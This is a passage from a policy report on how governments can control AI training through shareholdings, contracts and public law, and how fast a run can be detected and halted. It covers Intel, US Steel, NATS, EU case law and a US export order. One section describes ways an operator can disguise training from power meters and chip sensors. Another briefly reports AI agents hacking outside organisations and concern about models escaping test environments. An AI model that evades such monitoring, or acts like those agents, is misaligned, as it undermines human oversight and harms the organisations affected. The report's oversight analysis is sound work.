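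### Intel exchanges conditions for shares

The American government got its stake in the chip maker Intel in exchange for subsidies it had already promised. Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 22 August, the government would pay Intel $8.87 billion and the Commerce Department would receive up to 433.3 million shares. Of that money, $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of a CHIPS Act grant and $3.17 billion came from Secure Enclave, another programme under the same Act. The department received 274.6 million shares when the deal closed on 27 August, and an escrow account holds the other 158.7 million until Intel receives the Secure Enclave money.

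In its press release, Intel (2025) put the US government's stake at 9.9 per cent and described it as passive, "with no Board representation or other governance or information rights". The Department of Commerce must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, and against anything the board doesn't recommend. It may vote as it likes only on a proposal that would breach the share agreement, prevent Intel from complying with it, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government.

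The government therefore has less influence as a shareholder than a pension fund with the same number of shares, because the fund could vote against the directors. Intel warned its other shareholders that the arrangement would reduce their influence too, since the government, possibly its largest shareholder, would normally vote with the board.

The government also gave up most of the conditions on its grant. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August records that the department removed the project milestones, its share of any excess cash flow, the workforce requirements beyond those set by law, and most other restrictions. The CHIPS Act's limits on foreign expansion and joint research remained, along with restrictions on dividends, share buybacks and some changes of control. If Intel breaks the remaining terms, it may have to repay some or all of the money.

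The Intel deal has been a very successful investment. Persuasion's *A New State Capitalism* values the stake at about $36 billion by the spring of 2026. But the deal was a poor way to keep control, because the government exchanged specific rights for shares it had promised not to use against the board. It may have had good reasons, since milestones would have been harder to enforce once Intel had received the cash, and officials may have cared more about keeping an American chip maker in business.

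Two of the terms could be useful in a compute deal. The first is a five-year warrant that lets the department buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51 per cent of its foundry, the business that makes chips. According to Boardroom Alpha (2026), Intel offered new shares at $95 in August 2026. At that price the warrant would be worth about $18 billion to the government, largely at the other shareholders' expense, which gives Intel a strong reason not to sell the foundry, although it still can.

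A developer could issue a similar warrant that took effect if it trained a model without an agreed test. Unlike a fixed fine, this penalty would grow with the developer's value, but it would disappear if the share price fell below the price in the warrant. That might happen to a struggling developer with the most reason to cut corners.

The second is the department's right to amend the agreement without Intel's consent in order to comply with future federal law. If Congress later attached safety duties to public shareholdings, officials could add them to an agreement like this one without renegotiating the whole deal.

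### One share in US Steel

At US Steel, the government got far more control with a single share and no investment. Japan's Nippon Steel needed the president's approval on national security grounds to buy the company for nearly $15 billion. President Trump gave it in June 2025, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement and issue a golden share. Such shares are rare in the United States, but Mondaq's *Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* gives older European examples, including Britain's share in the defence company BAE Systems.

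Fortune's *Nippon Steel’s takeover of U.S. Steel is done* (2025) reported that the companies did not release the security agreement when they completed the deal. Outsiders therefore rely on the company's charter, a press release and officials' statements. According to the law firm Cravath, media reports described a share that the government can't sell and that brings it no economic benefit. Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* lists a right to appoint one independent director and consent rights over cuts to promised investment. The government can also block the company from moving jobs overseas and, in most circumstances, from closing or idling plants.

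Under the charter, these consent rights belong to Trump or his designee while he is president. At other times, the Treasury and Commerce departments hold them, S&P Global reports. In November 2025, Trump delegated the consent rights to an under secretary of commerce and appointed a Commerce Department lawyer as the government's director (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*).

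The first reported use of the golden share came within three months of the deal. In September 2025 US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois, but promised not to lay off any of the roughly 800 workers. It reversed the decision later that month. WTTW News' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision* (2025) quotes a White House statement that the administration had intervened "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". The company declined to discuss this account.

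If the White House account is right, a veto can work quickly and without anyone formally using it. Officials didn't have to prove a breach or pay for the slabs. But the protection for Granite City ends in 2027, and the protection for US Steel's other plants ends in 2035. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the share perpetual, so the government could still hold it after some of the commitments attached to it have expired.

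The case also supports developers' fear that officials will use security powers for other ends. Keeping a steel plant in Illinois busy may help national security, but it also pleases voters there. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) quotes labour experts who expected the share to help the steelworkers' union in wage talks, because the company had already conceded some job protections to the government. They also thought US Steel might offer less on pay, since it can no longer freely change its investment plans if the economy weakens.

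Copying these terms for compute would leave out the most important power, the power to halt a run. The golden share lets officials stop US Steel from closing a plant, but it doesn't let them close one that the company wants to keep open. Lawyers could provide a similar power by requiring consent to continue. For example, the charter could require the public shareholder's approval before the company lets a customer start a run above a set size, add machines to it, or resume it after a failed test.

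### Air traffic control in Britain

Britain combined ordinary shares, a special share and a safety licence when it partly privatized its air traffic service, NATS, in 2001. Opponents of the sale feared that investors would cut spending on the system that keeps aircraft apart. The government kept 49 per cent of the shares, sold 46 per cent to a group of airlines and gave 5 per cent to employees. It also appoints some of the directors.

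The special share carries votes on only a few matters, such as winding up the company or changing protected parts of its constitution, and it gives the government enough votes to win on those matters. It protects the company's structure, and officials don't use it to manage radar operations.

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) supervises safety at NATS, which it owned until the government separated the two for the sale. NATS needs a licence for its main business, and the CAA can inspect NATS, change its procedures and issue enforcement orders. Under the Transport Act 2000, the CAA's first duty in regulating air traffic services is to maintain a high standard of safety. Ministers can also give NATS directions in the interests of national security. When the company's flight-planning system failed in August 2023 and disrupted more than 700,000 passengers' journeys, the CAA commissioned an independent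 review, and the government didn't need to use its shareholder votes to get it.

Being a shareholder cost the government money. The attacks of 11 September 2001 came weeks after the sale, air traffic fell, and NATS could not support its debts. In 2003 the government and the airport company BAA each put in £65 million. A government with shares in a failing computing facility could face the same choice between putting in more money and letting its stake lose value.

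NATS is a good model for dividing the work, but a compute deal can copy only part of it. The CAA's powers come from legislation and apply regardless of who owns the company. Without a similar law for training runs, the shareholders' agreement would have to provide for the inspections and orders that the CAA's licence provides for at NATS.

### What the EU's court allows

European governments have less freedom to create veto shares. EU law protects the free movement of capital, and the Court of Justice treats special public rights in a company as a restriction if they could discourage investors from other member states. A government must then show that the rights serve a legitimate purpose, such as public security, and go no further than necessary.

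In three judgments on 4 June 2002, the court distinguished lawful state controls over companies from unlawful ones. It rejected France's golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine, which required the minister's approval for large shareholdings and could block sales of certain assets, because investors couldn't tell on what grounds the minister might refuse. It also rejected Portugal's rules on investment in privatized companies. But it upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies. The Belgian minister could oppose only listed decisions about strategic assets, had 21 days to start the process after the company gave notice, and had to give reasons that a court could review.

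A year later Britain lost a case over its special share in BAA. The government had argued that the share was an ordinary arrangement under private company law, which any investor was free to accept or reject. The court disagreed, so a government can't avoid the rules just by putting a veto into a company's constitution.

A special German law let the state of Lower Saxony block major decisions at Volkswagen, although it owned only about a fifth of the company. Such decisions usually need 75 per cent of the votes, but the law required more than 80 per cent and also capped every shareholder at 20 per cent of the votes. In 2007 the European Court of Justice ruled that the two provisions together were unlawful. Germany removed the cap but kept the higher threshold, and in 2013 the court accepted that this complied with its judgment.

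A compute veto based on the Belgian shares would probably be the safest legally. It would cover a short list of decisions, state the safety criteria, set a deadline and allow an appeal. Twenty-one days would be reasonable for reviewing a large customer's contract but much too long for a run already under way. A clause letting a minister block anything he considered dangerous would be far more vulnerable to legal challenge. EU law therefore makes it hard for a government to reserve the broad power over unforeseen dangers that makes ownership valuable in Grossman and Hart's theory.

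### Proposals for stakes in AI developers

In the United States, the main dispute in 2026 has been about shares in the developers. It began as the government's portfolio of company stakes was growing quickly. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts government stakes in 40 companies and calls them "bids for control, without an exit strategy", unlike the rescues of past financial crises. That description fits US Steel well but Intel less well, because the government agreed to vote with Intel's board.

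Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed the largest stake. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on AI companies, paid in stock. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* reports that the tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales and would cover data centres and computing infrastructure as well as AI services. The public would therefore own half of many facilities and half of the developers that use them. Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI work from the rest.

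A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. According to Newsday, the bill's summary charges the commission with blocking harmful decisions and promoting helpful ones. Sanders adds in his opinion article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the government would have equal representation on each board. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

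The bill would give the commission a strong veto over new projects but no certain way to halt an existing one, because the public directors would have half of the board's votes and a tied vote normally defeats a proposal. If managers needed the board's approval to start a run, the public directors could prevent it by voting together. If the public directors proposed to stop a run that had already started, a tie would let it continue, unless the company's rules required the board to renew its approval during the run.

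OpenAI's own idea is much smaller. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reported, citing the Financial Times, that the company might give the government a 5 per cent stake and hoped other AI companies would do the same. The talks were at a very early stage. OpenAI presented the stake as a way to share the gains from AI with the public, perhaps by putting shares in accounts for American households. Axios adds that such a deal would probably need an act of Congress, because the CHIPS Act, which the government used to take its stake in Intel, doesn't cover it.

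A 5 per cent stake would give the government no control unless it carried special rights. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation appoints the company's entire board. Microsoft held more than a quarter of the shares at that time but couldn't use them to elect a director.

Some of the confusion in this debate comes from treating income and control as the same thing. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) asks separately which forms of ownership would redistribute AI's economic gains and which would strengthen public oversight. A household account of non-voting shares could do a great deal to redistribute gains but nothing to strengthen oversight, while a golden share would do a great deal for oversight and nothing for redistribution. Hart and Moore made the same distinction for firms in general. Because the two aims are separate, a government doesn't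 have to choose one ownership percentage to serve both.

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance in return for equity, against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* opposes even minority stakes, on the grounds that public ownership of important technology companies reliably leads to stagnation and cronyism. "Reliably" is too strong, given that NATS and many other state shareholdings have caused no obvious decline. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of the recent deals overlook their civic benefits.

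### Whether an owner regulates less strictly

A government with shares in a company loses money when its own regulators slow that company down. *The Shareholder President*, a law review article on the Intel deal, criticizes the government for becoming an investor in a company it also regulates without any of the safeguards that Congress had built into earlier rescues. Axios notes that a stake in OpenAI would give the government an interest in whether to limit a model's release.

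The size of the conflict depends on which company the government invests in. Suppose a thirty-day pause costs the facility company €75 million. A government with a third of the shares would lose €25 million, which is unlikely to deter it from supporting a pause if the suspected danger is serious. But if stopping a leading model cut the value of a €500 billion developer by a tenth, a 5 per cent stake would lose €2.5 billion and a 50 per cent stake €25 billion.

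Under the Sanders plan, voters would feel the loss as well. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay each American more than $1,000 a year. If a halt reduced the fund's value by a tenth, each person's payment would fall by about $100 a year. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, argues that if the companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. That is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but households would still notice the smaller payments.

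The best evidence on whether regulators are more lenient with public owners comes from American utilities and hospitals. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro (2016) compared public and private facilities subject to the same environmental laws. Their data covered more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act, and about 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act. They expected public facilities to comply less because raising prices or taxes to pay for improvements loses local politicians votes. They also expected regulators to find public facilities harder to punish, since a city can't go out of business and has political allies.

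The results supported both expectations. Public power plants and hospitals were 9 per cent more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Air Act, and 20 per cent less likely to be fined when they did. Public water utilities had 14 per cent more health violations than private ones, and regulators were 3 per cent less likely to take formal enforcement action against them for violations.

These findings don't transfer easily to a minority stake in a private company. Governments owned most of the public facilities in the study outright, and much of the difference lay in how often the facilities broke the law, not in how regulators treated them afterwards. A company with a 29 per cent public shareholder still has private owners who want a profit, and it can't count on voters to defend it. Public and private utilities may also differ in ways the records don't capture. The leniency over drinking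 water was small, although a regulator that hesitates to fine a city might hesitate more over an order that costs the treasury billions.

One common answer to the conflict is to keep the shares away from the regulator. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* proposes that a ring-fenced public fund hold any stake in an AI company, with its voting rights capped or suspended, so that no ministry that regulates or buys AI is also a shareholder. Konisky and Teodoro's findings give reason to doubt that this is enough. Regulators in their study were more lenient toward public facilities, even though most of the regulators worked for federal or state agencies and the facilities belonged to cities and other public bodies.

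A passive fund would also remove the safety benefit of owning shares, because that benefit depends on someone being able to vote. The government could solve this by having a public fund hold the ordinary shares and collect the dividends, while a safety institute holds a golden share that has no economic value but requires its approval for a short list of decisions. The institute would lose no money by stopping a profitable run. Finance ministry officials would still have reasons to object, but they would have to make their case to the institute, which would decide.

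## What it takes to stop a training run

A share, a lease or a grant agreement can give officials the right to halt a run, but they have to use it before the run ends. At the facility with 75,000 accelerators, they would have a few days to a few weeks.

### How fast a run advances

The length of a run follows from a simple formula:

total computation = accelerators × operations per second × utilisation × seconds.

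Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so a training run achieves only a share of their peak speed, called utilisation. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. At 40 per cent utilisation, 75,000 H100s perform 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 2.6 × 10²⁴ a day.

The facility therefore needs just under four days for 10²⁵ operations and about 39 days for 10²⁶. Regulators have used both numbers as thresholds. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The United States required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations from October 2023 to January 2025 (*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026). The larger run would take 51 days at 30 per cent utilisation and 31 days at 50 per cent.

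The table compares these times with some ordinary waiting periods.

| Period | Example | Share of a 10²⁶-operation run completed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Deadline in the halt clause drafted for a concession | 0.6 per cent |
| 7 days | Notice before a site inspection under the EuroHPC hosting agreement | 18 per cent |
| 21 days | Shortest time the EU allows a developer to answer preliminary findings | 54 per cent |
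| 30 days | Three ten-day waits before EuroHPC JU can cut a host's payments | 78 per cent |
| 60 days | Time a EuroHPC host has to fix a serious breach | Finished three weeks earlier |

A run of 10²⁵ operations would be over before any of these periods ended, apart from the first.

Contracts give a party in breach time to correct the problem because most breaches do little more damage in a month than in a week, and because clients don't want to lose a good contractor over a mistake. A training run, however, needs to pause first, with the machines idle or doing other work while the developer corrects the problem.

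### What power use and job records reveal

Officials need evidence before they order a pause, and some of it is available without the developer's help. During training, the chips compute together, then draw less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, giving the facility's power use a recognisable rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to find this rhythm with a meter on the facility's power supply. Inspectors can install and protect the meter without trusting the operator, and it has to take at least two readings a second. In simulations, the method recognised at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

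They also tried eight ways for an operator to disguise a run. Only one worked well, varying the amount of work in each cycle by extreme amounts. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the computation a model needed to reach the same quality by 93 to 267 per cent. If that held at the example facility, the 39-day run would take between 75 and 142 days.

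These results come from simulated power data, and Kimpson and colleagues point out that any load with a similar cycle can trigger the alarm. The facility in the example trains models openly, so officials would learn little from detecting a run. The meter would be more useful after they ordered a halt, because it could confirm that the rhythm had stopped. In the simulations, the main run had nine-tenths of the peak computing power, so a facility where several customers train at once would probably need separate meters on each customer's racks.

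Sensors inside the chips provide more detail. Kimpson and colleagues cite work by Rahman and Tajdari (2026), whose classifier identified training from such readings with 98.2 per cent accuracy. When an operator disguised the hardest workloads, accuracy on them fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. The operator also controls the hardware that produces the readings.

Job records can link a run to a customer. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises an argument that companies renting out computing power can serve regulators as securers, record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers. These companies already hold much of the necessary information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists chip-hours, accelerator types, network layout, power draw and bandwidth among the data they collect for commercial reasons.

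*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes an audit based on these records. For each customer, the provider multiplies the number of accelerators by their peak speed, utilisation and active time. It adds up all the jobs, compares the total with the hours it billed and reports to the government twice a year. Reporting twice a year may be enough for export controls, but four runs of 10²⁶ operations could finish at the example facility between two reports. The provider also does every step itself, so officials would depend on its honesty.

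An inspector with direct access to the records could do this calculation independently. In three weeks, 75,000 accelerators provide 37.8 million accelerator-hours. If the operator can account for only 30 million, the missing 7.8 million are enough for about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations at 40 per cent utilisation. An audit that leaves a fifth of the hours unexplained can miss a run above the AI Act's threshold.

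Records of computing jobs can also be false. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses checking a declared job by repeating part of it in a data centre that both sides trust. It also describes a physical restriction: dividing the chips into small groups, with connections too slow for the groups to share training results. At a co-funded facility, this restriction could limit the size of a run even if nobody was monitoring the job queue, but it would also make the machines less useful to legitimate large customers.

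### What only the model can reveal

Testers have to examine the model itself to find out whether it could help someone build a weapon, because power meters and job records don't show this. The terms of access determine how much the testers can learn.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed terms for evaluators' access to AI models. Evaluators can ask for a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for access as broad as the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators tested. Otherwise, the developer could learn the questions and train the next version to pass. A government could copy these terms into a compute contract and apply them to intermediate versions of a model.

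A training run can continue while a saved version is being tested. Suppose the developer hands over a version after every 10²⁵ operations, which is about every four days. If the tests take a week, the run will have completed almost 2 × 10²⁵ more operations by the time the results arrive. The contract has to specify whether the run pauses during testing. Pausing is safer but delays the run, so it makes most sense at a few agreed points where testers expect new abilities to appear.

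Testers can miss an ability because they didn't look for it or didn't know how to bring it out. A failed test is therefore much stronger evidence for halting than a passed test is for continuing.

### From suspicion to stopped machines

In the example, officials learn three weeks into a run that the developer skipped a safety test. If the run needs 10²⁶ operations and uses all 75,000 accelerators, it is 54 per cent complete and has just under eighteen days left.

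Warning of a missed test would probably come from a person, such as an engineer at the developer or a rival, rather than from a usage meter. The contract can help by requiring the developer and the operator to report a missed test within a day, and by giving their employees a protected way to contact the safety institute.

Officials then ask the operator what each customer is running, and the institute decides whether the evidence meets the contract's standard. The order to stop should go to the operator's duty engineer and the developer at the same time. If it went first to the site owner, then to the operator, and then to the developer, a weekend could pass before anybody acted.

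The duty engineer ends an ordinary job with a command in the scheduling software. Developers save the state of a run regularly, so even if it stops abruptly, they lose only the work since the last save. A developer that saves every hour can lose at most an hour of computing, or about €70,000 in hardware value.

A large customer may rent a whole block of machines and run its own scheduling software, which the operator can't control. The operator can still disconnect the network within the block. This stops the training because the chips can no longer exchange results, and it avoids the equipment damage that a sudden power cut might cause. The government could ask the operator to rehearse this on a small job once a year, so that the first attempt doesn't happen during an emergency.

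If officials take a day to confirm the missed test, the institute takes another day to decide, and the operator stops the run within six hours, the run will be 60 per cent complete. If the institute instead takes three weeks to agree on what counts as serious, the developer will have finished the run.

The developer should be able to appeal a halt order to an independent panel, and the operator and lenders may want the same right because they lose money too. The order has to stay in force during the appeal, since suspending it for eighteen days would decide the case in the developer's favour. The developer therefore has a strong claim to a fast decision. If the panel found the order unjustified, a ten-day limit on appeals would cap the government's compensation at €25 million, based on the daily rate in the drafted halt clause.

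### Why the developer has to sign

A matching halt clause in the tenant's contract protects the operator from a claim for damages if it obeys a government order to stop the run. The government still depends on the operator to enforce that order, however, and the operator earns rent from the tenant.

The government can get an enforceable right of its own in two ways. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets someone who hasn't signed a contract enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, so the tenant's contract could name the safety institute. Alternatively, the operator could admit large tenants only after they sign a short agreement with the government. The second option is clearer and can cover things a rental contract normally wouldn't, such as what the developer does at other sites. The developer's parent company should sign as well, because the tenant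 may be a subsidiary with few assets.

Other sites matter because a saved model is easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 14 terabytes if each parameter needs 14 bytes, including the data required to resume training. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in under twenty minutes. The developer may also routinely keep backup copies elsewhere, in which case there would be no transfer to intercept.

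After three weeks, the run in the example needs another 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations. At the same utilisation, a site with 100,000 H100 equivalents could complete them in 13 days, sooner than if nobody had intervened. A site with 25,000 would need 53 days. The developer might not need a single large site. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes that recent methods have made training across scattered hardware more feasible, although developers still prefer to concentrate their machines.

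The developer has to promise not to continue training the model, or any copy of it, anywhere until the pause ends. This promise is hard to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that each provider's records cover only its own machines, and a customer turned away by one provider can split its work among several others. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses proposals for providers to report how much computing each developer uses and to refuse service to firms without a licence. Such a system would help, but it requires legislation because a contract at one facility can't bind rival providers.

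The developer must also have to pay if it breaks the promise. Courts usually award damages for financial loss, and a government would struggle to prove that it lost money because a training run resumed. The contract can instead set a fixed sum. English courts will enforce that sum unless it is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects, and public safety is a strong interest.

Developers will object, with some justification, that paying for part of one building would give a government control over their work everywhere. The promise is easier to accept if it covers only the model under suspicion and ends when the pause does, which is all the government needs.

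### When a halt is worth its cost

A government that can stop a run still has to decide whether to do it. In simple terms, it should stop if

p × H > K + L + P,

where p is the probability of harm if the run continues, H is the size of the harm, K is the compensation the government pays, L is the lost output that nobody compensates, and P is the political cost.

The drafted halt clause sets K at €75 million for a thirty-day pause based on suspicion. If the developer loses another €100 million through delay and the government puts the political cost at €25 million, the total is €200 million. If the possible harm is €500 million, the pause is worthwhile only when the probability of that harm is above 40 per cent. That threshold falls to 2 per cent if the harm is €10 billion and to 0.2 per cent if it is €100 billion.

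The formula assumes that a pause prevents the harm. If a pause has only a one-in-four chance of doing so, because testers may find nothing or the developer may continue elsewhere, every threshold is four times as high. A weak promise from the developer therefore makes officials less likely to use the halt right.

Nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely, and two competent officials could easily differ by a factor of ten. A short pause for testing is often better than a long halt or doing nothing. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing €10 billion in harm, the expected harm is €100 million, which doesn't justify a thirty-day pause. A three-day pause costs €42.5 million, made up of €7.5 million in compensation, €10 million in delay and the same €25 million in political cost. If three days of tests would catch eight out of ten dangerous models in time to correct them, the pause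 would prevent €80 million of expected harm. If the tests also wrongly flagged one safe model in twenty, full pauses after failed tests, correct or not, would add about €11.5 million to the expected cost. The short pause would still have an expected net benefit of about €26 million.

The burden of that pause is mostly political, because officials have to accuse a company of something. If the contract schedules testing pauses for every large run, officials don't have to accuse anyone, and the gain roughly doubles.

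Idle machines and a delayed model cost society the same amount whoever pays, but a ministry pays compensation from its own budget, while the developer bears the cost of delay. A ministry will therefore halt runs too seldom if it must pay every time, and may halt them too often if it never pays. Linking compensation to fault, as the drafted clause does, partly addresses this problem. The treasury could reduce it further by paying compensation from a central fund.

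The political damage from a halt is harder to correct because voters can see an idle facility and a company threatening to leave, but not the accident that the halt prevented.

### One suspicion, four arrangements

How close the government gets to stopping the training run in the remaining eighteen days depends on how it provided its €1 billion. The halt clause could go into any of the four contracts, so the comparison includes it only in the concession and gives the other three terms like those governments have agreed to.

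Under a grant on American terms, auditors could use the operator's logs to confirm within days which tenant was training. But once officials had paid out the grant, they would have little left to withhold. The operator could ignore them, and the run would finish on day 39.

Under the concession, the run would stop within six hours of a valid order. It could stop this quickly because the operator, the tenant and the lenders would all have accepted the procedure in advance.

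Under a purchase contract, the government would hold the hours of about 24,000 accelerators, leaving 51,000 for the developer. The same run would take about 57 days and would be 37 per cent complete after three weeks. Officials could withdraw public hours from any user immediately, but this developer wouldn't be using them. They could threaten to cancel future purchases, but if the contract gave the consortium sixty days to correct a breach, the run would finish more than three weeks before the deadline.

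If the government owns shares in the facility company, its ability to stop a run depends on whether it controls the board. If it had appointed most of the directors, they could meet the same day and tell the managers to interrupt the tenant's training run. The company might then owe the tenant damages, and a government with two-thirds of the shares would bear two-thirds of that loss. A government with a minority on the board would have to ask the other shareholders to vote for a halt. Under British company law, directors have 21 days to call a meeting after shareholders request one, and can set the date up to 28 days later, so a vote can take seven weeks and might still go against a halt.

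### The EU's powers over models

Governments can also act under public law, which applies whether or not they have paid for any machines. The EU's powers over general-purpose AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers three weeks later.

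The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and then ask its developer for changes. According to the Commission's *Article 93* page, these can include measures to reduce a serious systemic risk, or restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who raised the possibility of a recall in September after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents.

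A developer that refuses a request risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, a stronger deterrent than most of the contract penalties discussed so far. But the Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

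The Commission has a faster route in urgent cases. Its implementing regulation lets it order interim measures before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and, at first sight, an infringement of the Act. One example in the regulation is keeping a model off the market. The Commission could argue that the regulation's examples are not exhaustive and that it can also order a pause in training. A developer would probably reply that an implementing regulation can't create a power that the Act doesn't contain. No court has settled the question.

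It is also unclear how far the Act covers a model that nobody outside the company can use. Guidance from the European Commission applies the rules to providers that place models on the EU market. One duty does apply during training, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering models used only internally, along with objections such as the exception for scientific research. In October 2026, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The same article includes doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment.

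In the example run, the Commission's most useful threat is probably a future ban on sales. The developer could finish training but might not be able to sell the model in Europe. That would deter a company that depends on European customers, but it would not protect against theft of the model or an accident during training.

The Commission also has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With so few specialists, the Commission could easily hold formal authority while developers make the real decisions.

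### The American order of June 2026

The United States acted much faster that summer. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Effective immediately, the company needed an export licence before giving any foreign national access, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

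The Commerce Department calls such a notice an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the letters as a fairly regular tool, which the department has used to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Using one against all foreign nationals everywhere was unprecedented.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models' cyberattack abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the danger, saying that Anthropic had seen only a narrow technique that exposed minor, known flaws and had found that other public models could do the same.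 The letter gave no details of the concern.

The order's legal basis was also open to challenge. According to an essay from the Harvard Law Review, one of the two provisions Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users in a defined set of countries. But the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The department had also previously advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". S&P Global reported that the head of Commerce's export control bureau told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to.

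A customer, the legal software company Legion LegalTech, was the first to sue, asking a court on 23 June to set the order aside, according to The Next Web (2026). Three days later Commerce allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. No contract had entitled the government to demand the commitments about future models. Commerce kept the option of reimposing the controls.

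The order stopped people from using finished models but did not directly affect the machines that train new ones. A similar order about an unfinished model would prevent a developer's foreign engineers from accessing it, which might interrupt a run at a company that employs many of them. It would not stop American staff from continuing the run on American machines.

### What contract rights add

The June episode shows that a government can withdraw a model within hours without owning anything, provided it has a broad law and is willing to stretch it. Contract rights are still useful because they can stop a training run, which the June order could not do. A developer that signed a halt clause would also find it harder to argue that the government had exceeded its powers.

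A halt clause in a contract can take effect at once and still give the developer a decision from an independent panel within ten days. American procurement law offers speed and a fair hearing under separate statutes. According to Lawfare, one lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds only after thirty days' notice, a chance to respond and access to a court. The other requires no notice, and rules out court review if the government limits disclosure of its decision.

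Published criteria would also be an improvement, because developers could plan and budget for them. The Trump administration has since built a framework for testing advanced models before release, but Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* that the administration has not published it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers.

Contracts and public law can also support each other. An auditor who tests an unfinished model under the contract may find evidence that a regulator would otherwise get only after release. The auditor can share that evidence with the regulator only if the confidentiality clause allows it, so the government should ask for this exception when negotiating the contract.

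## How public rights weaken over time

The comparison of the four arrangements was based on the contracts as originally signed. But a facility can operate for decades, and in that time the parties may rewrite the contract, the operator will replace the machines, new investors may buy shares and ministers will change. Any of these changes can leave the government with weaker rights than it paid for.

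### Renegotiation

The best record of how long such contracts last before they are renegotiated comes from Latin America, where governments handed much of their infrastructure to private firms from the mid-1980s. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004) compiles data on about 1,000 of these contracts, and its main figures cover 942 concessions in 17 countries. It counts a renegotiation only if the parties made a significant change that the contract had not provided for, which excludes routine price reviews.

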